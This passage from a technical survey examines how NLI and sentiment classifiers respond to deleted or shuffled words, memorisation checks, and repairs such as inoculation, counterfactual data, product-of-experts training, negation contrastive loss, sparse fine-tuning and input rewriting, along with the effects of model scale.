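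In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied such edits to both sentences of NLI pairs. They tested four open models (Qwen3.8-27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and four models accessed through a provider's service in November 2026. For comparison, they also tested RoBERTa models fine-tuned on NLI data. The eight general models worked zero-shot. All except Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, gave the label directly. The table shows R in per cent, with MNLI before the slash and the average of ANLI's three rounds after it.

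| System | No nouns | No verbs | Single words shuffled | Runs of three shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 / 24 | 81 / 66 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 / 19 | 79 / 49 | 52 / 2 | 72 / 20 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 / 14 | 76 / 50 | 52 / 2 | 70 / 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 / 29 | 74 / 60 | 46 / 15 | 69 / 34 |
| GPT-4o | 56 / 26 | 71 / 64 | 46 / 26 | 64 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 / 25 | 64 / 58 | 42 / 21 | 55 / 33 |
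| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 / 25 | 66 / 56 | 32 / 18 | 50 / 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 / 23 | 50 / 47 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 / 38 | 60 / 68 | – | – |

When nouns were deleted, the systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72 per cent of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. When single words were shuffled, the OLMo models kept about half of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but fell almost to chance on ANLI. The study did not fine-tune these general models on MNLI, yet they kept much of their MNLI accuracy on damaged text, as RoBERTa did.

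Premise length may explain part of the contrast. ANLI's premises are passages rather than single sentences, so shuffling one moves related words much further apart. That could lower the ANLI scores even if both datasets contained the same shortcuts. Length is less likely to explain the noun results, because deleting nouns leaves the other words in order.

Recentring greatly affects the results of these tests. When nouns were deleted from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent on complete text. Its R is 49 with recentring but would be 22 if calculated from its raw answers. The figures for Mistral and Grok come from raw answers, so they may be too low.

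Grok 4.7 is the only system without a large gap between the datasets, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it on only the first 400 items of each task. Sampling error alone could move its MNLI figure by more than ten points, and its figures for the two datasets, 43 and 38, are only five points apart. One reasoning model tested on a small sample can't settle whether reasoning changes the pattern. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral kept 36 on MNLI and 23 on ANLI.

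### Whether the models remember the test

MNLI has been on the web for years, so a general model may have met its test pairs in pretraining. It might then recognise a pair from the words that remain and recall the label. Shortcuts such as negation words would also protect accuracy, because they remain after the nouns have gone. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three indicators to check for memorisation:

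- They hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. In a first attempt, Qwen often succeeded by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word occurred nowhere else in the item, Qwen restored 29 per cent of the words in MNLI and 27 to 34 per cent in the ANLI rounds.
- They measured how probable a model found the least likely tokens in each item, since a model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it has seen. OLMo 3 32B had its highest scores on the first two ANLI rounds, whose passages come from Wikipedia. Qwen showed no such pattern.
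- They searched OLMo's public pretraining data for exact sequences of 13 words from the items. They found 72 and 71 per cent of the premises in the first two ANLI rounds but only 21 per cent of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses were rare for both datasets, at 1 to 4 per cent.

OLMo did much worse on ANLI, where it should have done best if familiar text protected a model against missing words. For the four open models, the researchers also compared items whose premises appeared in the OLMo data with items whose premises did not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The average difference was less than one point.

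These checks have gaps. The search could find only exact copies, and it covered the training data for OLMo 2 because no index for OLMo 3 existed yet. The training data of the other models are not public. The high counts for ANLI are weak evidence that a model memorised the test, because a model that had seen only the source passages, without the hypotheses and labels, would have no answers to recall.

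If general models rely on shortcuts, deleting nouns should reduce their accuracy less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier can label. This held for Qwen and both OLMo models. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these items than on the others when nouns were deleted, and 10.2 points less when words were shuffled. When only nouns and verbs were kept, all three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on these items than on the others, presumably because the words that revealed the label were also deleted. But GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on these items when nouns were deleted, and Mistral showed no difference. On MNLI itself, the evidence for shortcuts is good for three models and weak for the rest.

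### Pairs that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. Most premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the tested models, wrote hypotheses for these premises in two styles. One followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended label, and the researchers kept only the pairs that every volunteer labelled as intended. This left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 in the style that avoided cues. Each of the other 52 items paired sentences from the first and current versions of Wikipedia articles.

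The table gives the range of R across the models, in per cent.

| Edit | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns deleted (eight models) | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept (seven models) | 42–59 | 62–74 |

After the nouns were deleted, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the other set. When only nouns and verbs remained, every model tested this way kept less on the MNLI-style pairs. Grok followed the pattern here too, with 50 per cent on the MNLI-style pairs and 42 per cent on the other set after noun deletion. Memorisation can't explain the pattern, because no model can have memorised these pairs. A general difference in difficulty can't explain it either, because it would favour the same set under both edits.

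The reversal shows where the useful information is, but not whether using it is a mistake. In "The lot had not been vacant", the word "not" is a known cue for contradiction, and it is also the reason the sentence contradicts "The lot had been vacant". Deleting "not" removes both the cue and the contradiction. The hypothesis-only classifier separates the two better because it never sees the premise. It scored 65.5 per cent on the new MNLI-style pairs and 41.9 on the others, compared with 54.3 on MNLI itself, so the two language models that wrote the new pairs seem to have exaggerated the patterns in MNLI.

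Other features of the new set limit what we can conclude from the exact figures. Most pairs had a single annotator, and none of the 14 annotators was a native English speaker. The hypotheses without cues were also longer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used one prompt template per task in all the experiments, so another wording could change the scores, though it would probably not reverse a pattern that every model shared.

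A model can also score well on damaged text because it already knows the answer. The researchers tested six models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies evidence passages. With the passages removed, the five models for which they list a result kept 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance, most likely because they could answer many of the questions from what they had learned in pretraining. The same may be true of ANLI, whose hypotheses often concern facts from Wikipedia. Without the premise, GPT-4o kept 37 per cent of its above-chance performance on ANLI and 26 per cent on MNLI. A tester who deletes words should therefore also run the items without the premise or evidence. If accuracy is still high, the deletion test is weak evidence of how the model uses that text.

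### Training a classifier to use word order

One remedy is to add training pairs in which word order alone determines the label. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not entail "The actor paid the doctor", though the words are the same. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) describes adding up to 1,215 examples, made by swapping subject and object, to BERT's MNLI training set. With the medium and large sets of additions, BERT's accuracy on the subject-object pairs in HANS reached 100 per cent, compared with zero in the original test. Its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84 per cent. The additions were only about 0.3 per cent of the training set, whereas McCoy and colleagues had added 30,000 HANS-like examples.

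Training on swapped pairs did not help with every construction. On HANS pairs with a passive, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", BERT still scored only 13 per cent after training on the largest set of swaps. The verbs in swapped pairs also need checking, because if the doctor met the actor, the actor met the doctor, so a swap around "met" leaves an entailment.

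Other methods train the classifier to detect scrambled text. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on the task as usual. Its accuracy on shuffled RTE items fell from 80.8 to 64.0 per cent, closer to the 50 per cent that a sound classifier should score. On shuffled SST-2 items it fell only from 84.3 to 77.0 per cent. Average accuracy on normal text rose by one point on RTE and fell by 0.3 points on SST-2, so greater sensitivity to word order did little to improve benchmark accuracy.

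Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with one shuffled copy of each pair and rewarded it for giving the three labels equal probability on that copy. Its accuracy on normal text hardly changed (90.5 and 90.8 per cent). The share of pairs for which it still gave the correct label on at least one of 100 shuffled orders fell from 98.4 to 32.8 per cent. A third is about the lowest share a classifier with three labels can reach, although Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement because the figure is not close to zero. Random answers would bring it to 100 per cent, so the retrained model must give almost every shuffled pair the same label, which is right for a third of them. The useful change is in the model's probabilities, which a team can use to flag shuffled input.

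Forced Invalidation trains a classifier to give shuffled text a separate label, "invalid". In *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) added one shuffled example to the training data for every normal one, reordering runs of one, two and three words. After this training on MNLI, BERT labelled 94.5 to 99.5 per cent of shuffled MNLI pairs invalid, depending on the length of the runs and which sentence was shuffled. It mislabelled 1.4 per cent of normal pairs as invalid. It also labelled at least 93.9 per cent of shuffled ANLI pairs invalid, though it had never trained on ANLI.

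The separate label seems important. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues instead trained BERT to recognise scrambled sentences and then used it in a question-answering model, that model was no more sensitive to word order than before.

For a deployed classifier, even a small rate of false rejections matters, because scrambled text is rare. If one text in 1,000 were scrambled, the classifier would reject that one and about 14 normal ones. Few teams need a filter for scrambled text, so it matters more whether the training improves answers on normal sentences. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that, on HANS pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, it raised BERT's accuracy from 0.6 to 38.1 per cent when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and from 2.7 to 11.5 per cent when it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

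Both scores are still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper does not specify whether an answer of "invalid" counted as "not entailed". If it did, part of the gain could also come from scoring. Learning to reject scrambled text teaches a classifier to recognise normal sentences, but "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor" are both normal. To learn that they differ in meaning, the classifier needs training pairs whose label depends on that difference.

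## Retraining to diagnose and repair the failure

A classifier may score low on a stress test because it lacked suitable training examples or because it could not have learned from them. To investigate, a tester can train the classifier a little longer on a few examples from the stress test. This extra training is also the simplest repair, but a good result can be misleading.

### Inoculation

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) turned diagnosis by retraining into a procedure. The tester sets aside a small part of the stress test for training and measures the classifier on the rest and on the original test. The tester then continues training the classifier on the small part, stopping when accuracy on the original validation data has not improved for five passes, and measures it on both tests again. Repeating this with training sets of different sizes shows how many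 examples the classifier needs.

| Result | Stress test | Original test | What Liu and colleagues infer | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | rises to about the original score | stays the same | the training data lacked such examples | word overlap, negation |
| Nothing changes | stays low | stays the same | this kind of model has a deeper weakness | spelling, length mismatch |
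| The original score falls | may rise or not | falls | the stress test conflicts with the original data, for example in its mix of labels | numerical reasoning |

Liu and colleagues tested two pre-BERT networks on the stress tests of Naik and colleagues. Retraining one of them, ESIM, on only 100 examples, less than 0.03 per cent of the size of MNLI's training set, closed over 90 per cent of the gap on word overlap and negation.

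The spelling result leaves open whether the networks could learn to handle typos. Every example in the negation test ends in the same five words, so 100 training examples repeat the same pattern. Misspellings vary, and a small training set contains few of those in the test. Unfamiliar words do not fully explain the result, because a version of ESIM that also processed each word letter by letter improved no more. Still, a tester who sees no improvement should try a much larger and more varied set before concluding that the model is at fault. ESIM had little room to improve on length mismatch, where it scored only 2.5 per cent lower than on the original test.

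On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap after retraining on 100 examples, but it then did substantially worse on MNLI. It had probably not learned arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules score over 80 per cent on this test. For example, 35 per cent of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95 per cent of those are neutral. The procedure is useless on the antonymy test, where every label is contradiction.

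### Whether the classifier learned more than the template

ESIM may likewise have closed the gap on negation only by learning to ignore "and false is not true". In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of success by making the training and test examples differ in a controlled way. They used BERT fine-tuned on MNLI and generated hundreds of examples from each sentence template.

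One set concerned verbs such as "lend". "The allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land" entails "The allies have promised to lend some of their land to Italy". Rozen and colleagues made contradictions by removing the thing lent, which leaves "The allies have promised to lend Italy". The contradiction label is debatable, because a promise to lend land doesn't rule out a promise to lend the country. BERT initially answered "entailment" almost every time. After training on 4,000 examples, it got about 90 per cent of the contradictions right, and its MNLI accuracy fell by about 2 per cent. It did equally well with verbs that were not in these examples. But when it was trained on short, simple sentences, it did less well on long, complex ones.

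The other set compared numbers, as in "lasted more than 7 years" and "lasted more than 2 years". BERT seemed to learn this from about 10,000 examples, though its MNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 per cent. Rozen and colleagues then used only numbers from 30 to 49 in training. BERT did well on new examples in that range but stayed below 70 per cent on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples.

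They conclude that the model has an inherent weakness with numbers, but the narrow range of training examples could also explain the failure. Twenty numbers form only 400 ordered pairs, so BERT could have memorised which number is larger in each. When the numbers ranged from 2 to 999, BERT became nearly perfect after 100,000 examples. That range has almost a million ordered pairs, so if the numbers were well spread, BERT must have handled many pairs it had never seen. The experiment shows that BERT learns a narrow rule from narrow examples, but it is weaker evidence that BERT can't learn a broad one.

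A tester should hold out constructions from training as well as sentences. If the training examples add "not" to the main verb, the test should include "never", "nobody" and double negation. The DeBERTa model that She and colleagues trained on MoNLI would have passed a test that used the same construction as its training data, but failed where two negations cancel. To limit the drop in performance on the original test, Rozen and colleagues suggest mixing the new examples with the original training data instead of training on them afterwards.

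### How many training runs to make

The result of a repair also depends on chance. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of MNLI items. The table shows how widely their accuracy varied on HANS pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. The last column gives the estimated number of runs needed to compare two training methods.

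| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs of each method to detect a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 | 46 |
| Phrase after the subject ("The judge behind the manager...") | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 | 52 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 | 31 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 | 36 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
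| All five together | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 | 23 |

A team that trained one copy before a repair and one after it could see a rise or fall of 30 points that had nothing to do with the repair. McCoy and colleagues recommend several runs but don't give a number. A standard rule of thumb is

runs of each method = 16 × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest gain that matters. With that many runs, a true gain of size d has about an 80 per cent chance of showing up as statistically significant. For all five constructions together, a gain of 10 points takes 16 × 144 / 100, or about 23 runs of each method, but a gain of 30 points takes only three.

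Teams rarely know s in advance, so five runs of each method are a sensible start. If the difference is many times larger than the spread, five are enough. Otherwise, the formula gives the number of runs to aim for. The report should include the mean, standard deviation, lowest score and highest score for each construction and for the original test. It should also give the score of the copy the team will deploy.

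Choosing the copy with the best ordinary validation score doesn't solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task. The 15 per cent of runs with the best validation scores beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. Test error varied more between runs of the larger BERT, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points compared with 0.80 for the smaller one. A team can instead choose a copy by its score on one half of the stress test and report its score on the other half.

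More training may not fix a bad copy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a 2022 finding that, among the same 100 copies, those that did well on these HANS pairs and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins. Basins are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them, and ordinary training is unlikely to move a copy from one to another, so starting again with a different random seed may work better.

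### Counterfactually edited data

To make counterfactual training data, people edit an existing example just enough to change its label. In NLI, the same hypothesis can then appear with two labels, each with a different premise, so the hypothesis alone no longer determines the label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports that a hypothesis-only BiLSTM scored 69 per cent on SNLI but 44 per cent after retraining on a mixture of original and edited pairs.

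The next table gives the percentage accuracy of classifiers given both sentences. The edited test contains pairs with a revised premise and pairs with a revised hypothesis.

| Training pairs | Original test | Edited test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 49.6 |
| 1,670 original and 6,600 edited | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 64.3 |

Adding the edited pairs to the small original set did not lower any score, but if the team had spent its money on the same number of ordinary pairs instead, the classifier would have scored 4.3 points higher on the original test and 11.7 points lower on the edited one. The classifier trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs came within three points of the edited-data classifier on the edited test, so it is uncertain whether adding a few thousand edits to a large dataset would help much.

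A bigger concern is that the training and test edits were of the same kind. A model trained only on revised premises was 66.3 per cent accurate on revised premises, compared with 39.7 per cent after training on the 1,670 original pairs. But its accuracy on revised hypotheses, another kind of edit from the same project, was lower than after training on the original pairs, at 50.1 per cent compared with 59.5.

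Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits are too simple. They had a language model rewrite reviews more freely while steering them towards the opposite sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification in familiar and new domains, and in some settings worked better than training on hand-edited reviews. But freer rewriting makes it harder to know whether the label changed for the intended reason, so people still need to check a sample.

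### Discounting what a shortcut already explains

A team can also keep its training data and change the loss. Product-of-experts training needs a second model that sees only the suspected shortcut, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. During training, the main classifier's probability for each label is multiplied by the shortcut model's:

combined(label) = main(label) × shortcut(label) / sum of these products over all labels

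loss = −log combined(correct label)

If the shortcut model gives the right label a high probability, the loss is small and the main classifier learns little from that example. It learns most from examples the shortcut model gets wrong. After training, the team discards the shortcut model and uses the main classifier alone.

In MNLI, for example, 2,158 word-overlap pairs fit the overlap rule and 261 break it, so a model given only the overlap would learn to give entailment a probability of 2,158 / 2,419, or 89 per cent. Suppose the main classifier starts at 50 per cent for "entailment" and 50 per cent for "not entailment". The correction to the right answer's score is one minus that answer's probability.

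| Training | Correction per pair that fits the rule | Total | Correction per pair that breaks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 1,079 | 0.50 | 131 |
| Product of experts | 0.11 | 233 | 0.89 | 233 |

Ordinary training pushes the classifier towards the overlap rule about eight times as hard as away from it. With the product, the two pushes cancel, so the classifier has to learn some other difference between the two groups.

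That difference may be another shortcut, such as negation, which appears only in the premise in about half of the 261 exceptions. The choice of shortcut model also matters, because a hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap and would leave the main classifier relying on it. If the shortcut model is overconfident and gives the right label a probability of 99.9 per cent, the main classifier learns almost nothing from that example, even if it contains other useful information.

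The method also tends to lower accuracy on the original test, because the main classifier learns to do without cues that help an ordinary classifier there. In sentiment data, such a cue may be a word like "thrilling", which is real evidence. Discounting therefore suits NLI better than sentiment, and it helps little with misspellings, which mostly don't involve a shortcut. A team can measure the trade-off in accuracy by comparing results on the "easy" and "hard" items of Gururangan and colleagues before and after training.

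### Contrastive training on negation

Encoders tend to represent a sentence and its negation as nearly the same, because the two share most of their words and contexts. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trained an encoder to separate them. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions of each of 31,000 sentences, using "not", words such as "nobody", prefixes such as "non-", and words with the opposite meaning. It also wrote two hedged versions of each, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". Training pulls the original towards the hedged version and away from the negated ones:

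loss = −log [ e^sim(original, hedged) / (e^sim(original, hedged) + sum of e^sim(original, negated)) ]

Here "sim" is the cosine similarity between two sentence representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Training the encoder MPNet lowered the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39. It raised the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85, so the encoder had not simply learned to give a lower similarity to every sentence with "no" in it.

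The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2, while the average on 56 general datasets fell from 58.8 to 57.1. Among the general datasets, classification improved from 65.1 to 69.7, with particularly large gains on sentiment datasets, but document retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

The negation benchmarks mainly measure search and sentence similarity, so these results don't show how well an NLI classifier built on the encoder would do. Training with this loss also draws hedged sentences and their plain versions together, but NLI needs to distinguish them. For example, "she will probably go" doesn't entail "she will go", since she may stay at home. Yoon and colleagues' training objective addresses open questions rather than classification.

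### Changing less of the pretrained model

Fine-tuning can overwrite knowledge from pretraining that helps with unfamiliar text. *SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) limits the damage by training only the weights that matter most for the task. The method computes how strongly the loss responds to each weight, averages this over the training data, and freezes all weights except those with the largest averages. LoRA, a common alternative, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

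Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on T5-large, a language model with 738 million weights. SAFT trained 0.05 per cent of them for sentiment and 0.025 per cent for NLI. All scores are accuracy in per cent, and the shifted scores are averages over three datasets from other sources.

| Method | Sentiment, original | Sentiment, shifted | NLI, original | NLI, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 91.2 | 56.2 | 89.3 | 46.2 |
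| LoRA | 90.4 | 57.7 | 89.2 | 46.8 |
| SAFT | 89.6 | 58.3 | 86.7 | 48.2 |

For sentiment, SAFT improved the score on all three shifted datasets. For NLI, the whole gain came from one dataset, where accuracy rose from 38.8 to 57.4 per cent. On the other two, it fell by about 6 and 7 points. The scores may also overstate SAFT's benefit, because Nguyen and colleagues report the best results on shifted data, and the share of trained weights differs between tasks. A team that doesn't know how its data will shift can't choose the share that way. LoRA gained less but barely lowered the score on NLI's original test.

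Another approach trains all the weights on a task that resembles pretraining. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) add "This movie is" and a blank to each review, then train the model to fill the blank with a word that stands for the right label. This replaces the usual output layer, whose weights start out random.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa with a prompt format raised its SST-2 accuracy under misspellings chosen to cause errors from 45.2 to 50.5 per cent. Accuracy on clean text was 93.9 per cent, compared with 93.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Raman and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets and tested each copy on the other four. The prompt format scored about two points higher on average, but training took about twice as much computation.

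Raman and colleagues' follow-up tests, on yes/no questions about a passage, help to explain the gain. Under an attack that replaced words with synonyms, ordinary fine-tuning scored 28.2 per cent. Removing the larger of the two new layers raised this to 37.4, so the random weights seem to cause part of the weakness. The prompt format scored 35.9 with one prompt and 42.9 when they averaged the results of four, so about half of its gain came from the averaging. The choice of answer words hardly mattered, since "jack" and "john" worked almost as well as meaningful labels. Without pretraining, the prompt format had no advantage.

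### Rewriting the input

Teams that can't retrain a classifier can change the text it receives. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), O'Brien, Ng and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 16 examples of the classifier's training text and asked it to rewrite each input in the same style. They then averaged the classifier's probabilities over the original and four rewrites.

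With rewriting, a BERT classifier trained on Amazon reviews improved from 52.1 to 57.2 per cent on three shifted sentiment datasets and from 90.4 to 90.9 on Amazon reviews. Among older ways of producing variants, translating the text into German and back gave only 52.4 per cent on the shifted datasets, and replacing single words gave 51.4. Rewriting added only 1.7 points for T5-large on the same datasets, and Falcon, a prompted language model with 7 billion parameters, lost 3.0 points.

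Most of the computation goes into running a language model on every input. O'Brien and colleagues reduced it by rewriting only the texts on which BERT was uncertain. They rewrote 57 per cent of the shifted sentiment texts and kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points. Most of the benefit came from the first two rewrites, so making fewer rewrites could reduce computation further. But this method leaves out texts that BERT misclassifies with high confidence, which may include some with negation.

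Rewriting can also change the right answer. The prompt included an instruction to change the text's details if necessary, and in sentiment classification the method introduced slightly more errors than it corrected on negative texts. Dropping "not", which would turn "not great" into "great", would be especially damaging. In NLI, rewriting the premise and hypothesis separately may also break the relation between them. Before adopting the method, a team should check a sample of rewrites for lost negations. If spelling or informal language is the only problem, text cleaning is cheaper and changes less.

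### Which gains reach shifts outside the training data

Training on altered examples can produce the largest gains, but mostly on tests that resemble those examples. Inoculation closed over 90 per cent of a gap with 100 examples of one template, while the classifiers trained on edited premises got worse on edited hypotheses. Truong and colleagues' comparison of encoders shows the same pattern. An earlier version of MPNet trained on negation scored 69.4 on a benchmark whose training portion it had seen, compared with 34.9 for the original MPNet. On a test of search queries with exclusions, it scored 46.8, while the original scored 69.3. Truong and colleagues' own encoder improved on all four negation benchmarks, and they found no exact matches between those benchmarks and their training examples. This is the best evidence here that training on varied negation can carry over to new tests.

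Weight-sparing training, the prompt format and rewriting don't use examples of the shift, so their gains are real transfer, but they are small. Rewriting recovered about 13 per cent of the gap between BERT's scores on Amazon reviews and on the shifted sentiment data, and SAFT recovered about 6 per cent for T5-large. These datasets come from different sources and mix many difficulties, so the averages don't show whether either method helps with negation or word order.

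The published gains also don't support a ranking of the repairs. O'Brien and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both fine-tuned T5-large on the same Amazon data and tested it on the same three shifted datasets. Before any repair, one model scored 58.1 per cent and the other 56.2. That difference of about two points is as large as the gain from either repair. O'Brien and colleagues ran their test four times, varying the rewrites but not the classifier's training, so the small spread they report doesn't include variation from training. A team choosing between repairs needs to train each one several times from the same starting model and compare them on a shift that was not used to develop any of them.

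## How far larger models and more pretraining help

If repairs don't improve a classifier enough, a team can fine-tune a different pretrained model, usually a larger one. But newer models differ from BERT in several ways at once, and not all of these differences help on tests that differ from the training data.

### Four things people call scale

BERT has a base and a large version pretrained on the same text, so comparing them isolates the effect of more parameters, the adjustable weights in a network. The effects of the quantity and variety of pretraining text are harder to separate. The large version of RoBERTa is about as big as that of BERT but was pretrained on more, and more varied, text, so its advantage could come from either.

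A team can also prompt a general model instead of fine-tuning one. The general model is usually larger and pretrained on more text, but it has also had less exposure to the shortcuts in the task's training data, so a good result doesn't show that size was responsible.

The amount of pretraining text alone can't explain why pretrained encoders do better on shifted data. Many older classifiers used GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens, roughly 280 times as many as BERT. But GloVe gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so it gives a classifier no information about how words combine.

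### Text from a new domain

Hendrycks and colleagues compared 13 models, from simple word counts to RoBERTa. On a sentence-similarity task, an older recurrent network lost over 35 per cent of its score when the text came from a new source, while RoBERTa's score rose slightly. RoBERTa was also more robust to shifted data than BERT-large, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to RoBERTa's larger and more diverse pretraining data. DistilBERT, the compressed version of BERT, was less robust than the original.

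More parameters did not reduce the gap between familiar and shifted data for either BERT or ALBERT. Larger versions can still be useful. If a larger model gains two points on both kinds of text, users see fewer errors even though the gap stays the same.

Pretraining also made a classifier's confidence more useful for spotting unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave SST-2 classifiers newsgroup posts, captions and other text unlike film reviews, and set confidence thresholds that caught 95 per cent of it. With the older models, the threshold for newsgroup posts also rejected nearly all the film reviews. Pretrained encoders always did better than chance, but their confidence on unfamiliar text still overlapped with their confidence on reviews.

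Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, examined which of the usual tests newer models still do badly on. They collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from papers published between 2020 and 2022, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and prompted a few others. They considered a domain shift resolved if at least one fine-tuned model scored over 90 per cent on familiar data and lost no more than three points on the shifted data.

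Fourteen pairs met this standard. The table shows some of the sentiment and NLI results, in per cent, each for the model with the smallest loss.

| Training data | Shifted test | Model | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp reviews | T5-11B | 95.99 | 97.45 |
| SST-2 | Amazon reviews | T5-11B | 95.99 | 95.73 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | T5-11B | 95.99 | 95.30 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | DeBERTa-v3-base | 91.41 | 91.09 |
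| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 (124 million) | 90.79 | 90.15 |
| MNLI | SNLI | T5-11B | 91.46 | 90.16 |

These results look better than they should because they come from the best of 19 models, and one of the shifts is very small because the SST-2 sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes. Still, small models passed many of the tests, and even OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, scored two points higher on Yelp than on the IMDb reviews it was trained for. A team that moves a sentiment classifier from one kind of review to another therefore has little reason to pay for a very large model.

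That conclusion may not extend beyond reviews like these. T5-large lost an average of 35 points when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three other sentiment datasets. In NLI, models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI but poorly on DNLI, which is based on dialogue.

BOSS, a 2023 benchmark, was designed to measure such shifts more systematically, with five language tasks and 20 groups of samples. The survey *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that, on BOSS, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to do better on shifted data. It also reports that fine-tuning can make domain-specific models more robust. Neither finding shows whether a fine-tuned classifier does better than a prompted one on a given shift.

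### Why pretraining can weaken a shortcut

Pretraining can help a classifier learn from the few examples that contradict a shortcut. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) identifies this as a reason for pretrained models' robustness. A network that starts from random weights must learn what subjects and objects are before it can learn anything general from pairs like "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". A pretrained encoder already represents much of that grammar, so it can learn from a few such pairs which knowledge the task requires.

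Two earlier results fit this account. BERT learned to handle swapped subjects and objects from a small number of added examples, and it learned MoNLI's rule for "not" much better with pretraining than without.

The mechanism also implies that the number of exceptions to the word-overlap rule matters. At MNLI's rate, a random sample of 5,000 pairs would include about three, and a sample of 50,000 about 33. Kannangara and Dutta (2026, *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*) trained a small DeBERTa model on samples of these sizes, with paraphrases added. Its HANS accuracy rose from 52.0 to 68.2 per cent with the larger sample, while its MNLI accuracy rose only from 83.3 to 87.4.

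The extra exceptions may explain the larger gain on HANS, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Most of the first gain came between 8,000 and 10,000 pairs, where the score jumped from 52.4 to 60.8 per cent. This sudden jump may be partly due to differences between training runs, which McCoy and colleagues found to be large on HANS.

More pretraining text can also change which rule a model learns when more than one fits the training examples. Suppose every training sentence labelled "yes" has a plural subject and begins with "the", while no sentence labelled "no" has either feature. A classifier could learn the rule about plural subjects or the rule about the first word, since both fit the data equally well. A test sentence such as "The dog sleeps", which begins with "the" but has a singular subject, shows which rule the classifier learned.

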